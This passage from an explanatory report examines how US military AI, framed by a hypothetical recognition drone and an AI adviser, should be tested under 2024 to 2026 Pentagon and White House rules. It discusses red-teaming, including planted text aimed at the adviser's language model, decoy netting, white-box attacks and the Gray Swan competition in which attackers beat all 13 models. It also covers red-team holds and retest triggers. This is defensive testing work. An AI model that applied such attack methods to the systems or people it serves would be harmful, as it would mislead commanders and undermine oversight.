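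The manual, as issued in December 2024, concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples and does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or other advanced types of AI. It would therefore cover the drone's recognition model but not the adviser or a route planner that learned by trial and error. Testers can still test these excluded components, but the manual has no procedures for doing so. The Pentagon intended to update the manual once suitable procedures matured, so anyone planning a test should check the current edition.

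An officer relies on the drone and the adviser together, so a gap between their test rules matters. In the invented test, the drone photographed a gun barrel under netting, but the adviser could still recommend sending the reserve away because four false reports outweighed that picture and two others. A team that followed the manual for the drone and had no rules for the adviser could pass the drone and miss this failure because it never tested the adviser.

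### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, thirteen months after the manual took effect, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a strategy to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models. In it, the Department of War (2026) also plans a network of AI agents to help with everything from campaign planning to strikes, which is the kind of work the adviser does.

Two of the strategy's orders directly affect testing. The Pentagon's AI office must arrange for the latest models to be ready for use within 30 days of their public release, and the Pentagon must make this speed a main criterion when it buys models. The strategy also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers that officials must eliminate, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT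 Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth said in a speech that the Pentagon now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

The board can't waive an act of Congress, and part of the operational test system is set by statute. But a rule that exists only in a Pentagon manual, as the rule on secret test data appears to, is easier to set aside. The under secretary for research and engineering, who set up the board, also oversees developmental testing of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, so one office has the awkward job of both insisting on tests and hearing complaints that they take too long.

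A later memorandum on counter-drone weapons gives a more detailed picture of how the Pentagon wants officials to handle such complaints. As described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth told commanders in September 2026 to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. Where tests point to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the paperwork catches up. They must also use test results that another service has already accepted. (Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memorandum in November, Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports.)

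The memorandum doesn't cover reconnaissance drones, but parts of it would suit one. For example, the drone's test results support a restricted approval, such as one that lasts three months and applies only to farmland. Relying on another brigade's test results is riskier. If that brigade tested the same drone in a desert, the battalion could learn little from its figures about netting in a wood, and would need to know what tricks the brigade's red team tried.

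### The case for speed

While approval of a useful drone is pending, soldiers search the woods for tanks on foot. A test report records the drone's misses but not the patrols that would have been safer with it, so a cautious official can easily overlook the danger of delay. The strategy goes further and tells the Pentagon to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It gives no figures for this judgement, which covers all military AI. The judgement is probably right for a tool that summarises supply reports, but it can't be right for every system.

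The strategy also calls for developers to get feedback from operators within days and push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", which could help against deception in particular. If the engineer platoon spent six weeks designing netting to fool version 4.2 of the recognition model, the netting might stop working as soon as version 4.3 was installed. It is uncertain how often this would happen, because attacks often still work on the next version, as the patch in *Beyond Crash* did. Updates also introduce new blind spots, which the enemy may find before the testers do.

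Even critics such as Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of many old barriers long overdue. They argue that the Pentagon now has to build the capacity to evaluate what it adopts.

### The case that testing has not kept up

Kane and Chaudhry mainly argue that language models change too often for the old practice of testing a system once and using it for years. Suppose, for example, that a supplier releases a new version every 30 days, the battalion starts using each version 30 days after its release, and a full test campaign takes 45 days. One team working without a break can test two of every three versions, and it finishes each test 15 or 30 days after the battalion starts using that version. The team could run its stored cases on every version in a day or two and save field trials for the versions that change most, but the battalion would then rely on a partial test most of the time.

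They also argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators stop trusting a model whose faults nobody has identified and then work around it. Special operators in Somalia did something similar when they disconnected the first Project Maven software. Kane and Chaudhry report that so far under the strategy, the Pentagon has missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects and has published nothing on their status. The missed deadline is evidence that waivers alone don't produce working systems quickly, but it doesn't show how well the projects were tested.

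In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the 10 said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. The staffing shortage is more worrying, because the division that teaches the principles had filled three of its 10 posts and the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

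### NSPM-11

In June 2026, President Trump signed a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The text supports that reading, since it calls for agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and rapidly adopt the most advanced models. But it also makes assurance one of its four pillars and requires rigorous testing of every AI system the agencies adopt. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside the conditions a system was built for, which an enemy will try to create.

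Several of its deadlines concern testing:

- By early September 2026, the Secretary of War had to update Directive 3000.09, and he must review it every year after that.
- Also by early September, White House officials had to draw up a plan for computing resources that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.
- By early October, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard test methods for AI in national security.

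The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update to the directive. The test methods may never be fully public, because the order allows officials to classify them. Rules on testing language models would naturally belong in those methods, so their content is important to test teams like the adviser's.

Kane and Chaudhry criticise the memorandum for demanding new models within a month and for naming no office responsible for assurance. The first criticism fits the January strategy better, because the memorandum's public text sets no such deadline, though it also has a classified annex. The second is partly fair. The memorandum requires named officials to write the test methods and a strategy for managing AI risk, but it assigns no one to check that programmes follow them and provides no funding.

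A reorganisation could change who does the testing. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one new office is expected to handle developmental testing, and a task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. Testers who work beside the users will understand the mission better, but they will answer to a commander who wants the system soon. These plans are not settled, and in December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support in Congress as shaky.

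### Should a red team be able to stop fielding?

Some reformers want testers to have the power to hold a system back. Ruzic, in *Algorithmic Fratricide*, would keep a targeting model out of operational trials until it passed the red team's deception scenarios. The best reason to give testers this power is that warnings are easy to ignore. Gerber's team at Central Command questioned the assumption that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban, but nobody was required to tell the decision-makers. A red team that can only report its findings can be right without affecting the decision, especially when its superiors measure success by the speed of deployment.

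The objection to letting a red team block fielding is that the commander should decide which risk to take, because he faces the consequences of either choice. If the red team blocks the drone, he has to send a patrol into the wood instead. A red team will also nearly always find a flaw. Attackers in the Gray Swan competition beat all 13 models they tried, so a rule that any successful attack stops fielding would amount to a ban on language models. Directive 3000.09 similarly accepts some risk from weapons. It notes that a weapon that never fires would carry the least risk, and it calls for programmes to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives.

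Setting thresholds in advance would weaken the objection. The drone's test team and the commander could agree before the first flight that the adviser fails if matching false reports produce more than 20 dangerous recommendations in 100, so a result of 40 would be a failure. But a fixed threshold can be too strict or too lenient. If the enemy is about to attack and the battalion has no other way to combine its reports, a flawed adviser with a human check may be better than no adviser.

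Letting the red team impose a hold that a named commander can lift seems better than giving it a veto. The red team could stop fielding when a system misses an agreed threshold, or when nobody has tested the version the battalion is about to receive. To lift the hold, the commander would have to sign a statement of the fault he accepts, his reasons and the date the approval expires. In an emergency that might take him an hour. The counter-drone memorandum already requires a signature from anyone who refuses a request, and the hold would also require one from anyone who approves a system over the red team's objection.

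Signing to lift a hold can become routine for commanders. If they lift 40 holds out of 40, either the thresholds are too strict or nobody is reading the findings, so someone outside the programme should count the holds lifted. The red team must also be independent of the contractor and of the programme manager, whose schedule it may upset. DARPA's SABER, in which a government team attacks systems that other developers built, is a possible model.

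### What should trigger a retest

A fielding decision applies to one version of a system in one set of conditions, and both will change. Under Directive 3000.09, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. The enemy can therefore make an approval out of date even if the weapon hasn't changed. The manual adds new sensors and new data sources to the changes to watch for, and tells programme managers to write down before fielding what will trigger further tests.

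The counter-drone memorandum has a stricter rule, which bars a service from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time, but it is hard to tell from a description whether a change to an AI system is material. An update to the drone's camera software may look like routine maintenance and still make the recognition model worse. Running a quick set of stored test cases after every change would show which changes need a full retest.

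The drone's test team might agree on a list like this one with the battalion.

| What happens | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the recognition model or update the camera software | Reruns the stored flights the same day, including tanks in the open, then stages a few deceptions |
| The supplier changes the adviser's language model | Reruns the 360-run grid and the sets of false reports, then writes new planted text for the new model |
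| Soldiers capture a new kind of netting or dummy tank | Flies over it before the developers see it |
| The battalion moves from farmland to snow or forest | Restricts the drone until a field test there |
| The enemy recovers a drone with readable memory | Runs white-box attacks on the current model |
| The drone makes a serious error that nobody can explain | Recreates the encounter and changes one condition at a time |
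| The commander's written acceptance expires | Retests the faults he accepted |

The second row depends on the battalion finding out that the model has changed. A supplier that runs a language model on its own computers can change it without telling anyone, and the adviser would look the same on the officer's screen. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Under the manual, testers should support a return to earlier versions when problems appear, so the contract should also require the supplier to keep the old version available.

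Other triggers depend on someone watching the system in use, and that may not happen. KJZZ reports that three of the 10 officials in the auditors' survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

Even good monitoring will miss a deception that works perfectly. If netting hides thirty vehicles, the drone reports an empty wood, the adviser repeats it and no alarm sounds. The battalion can look for such failures by sending patrols to a random sample of the places the drone called empty. If 60 patrols find nothing, vehicles could still be hidden in up to about 5 per cent of all the places the drone called empty. If a patrol finds a tank, the team can use that case in its next test.
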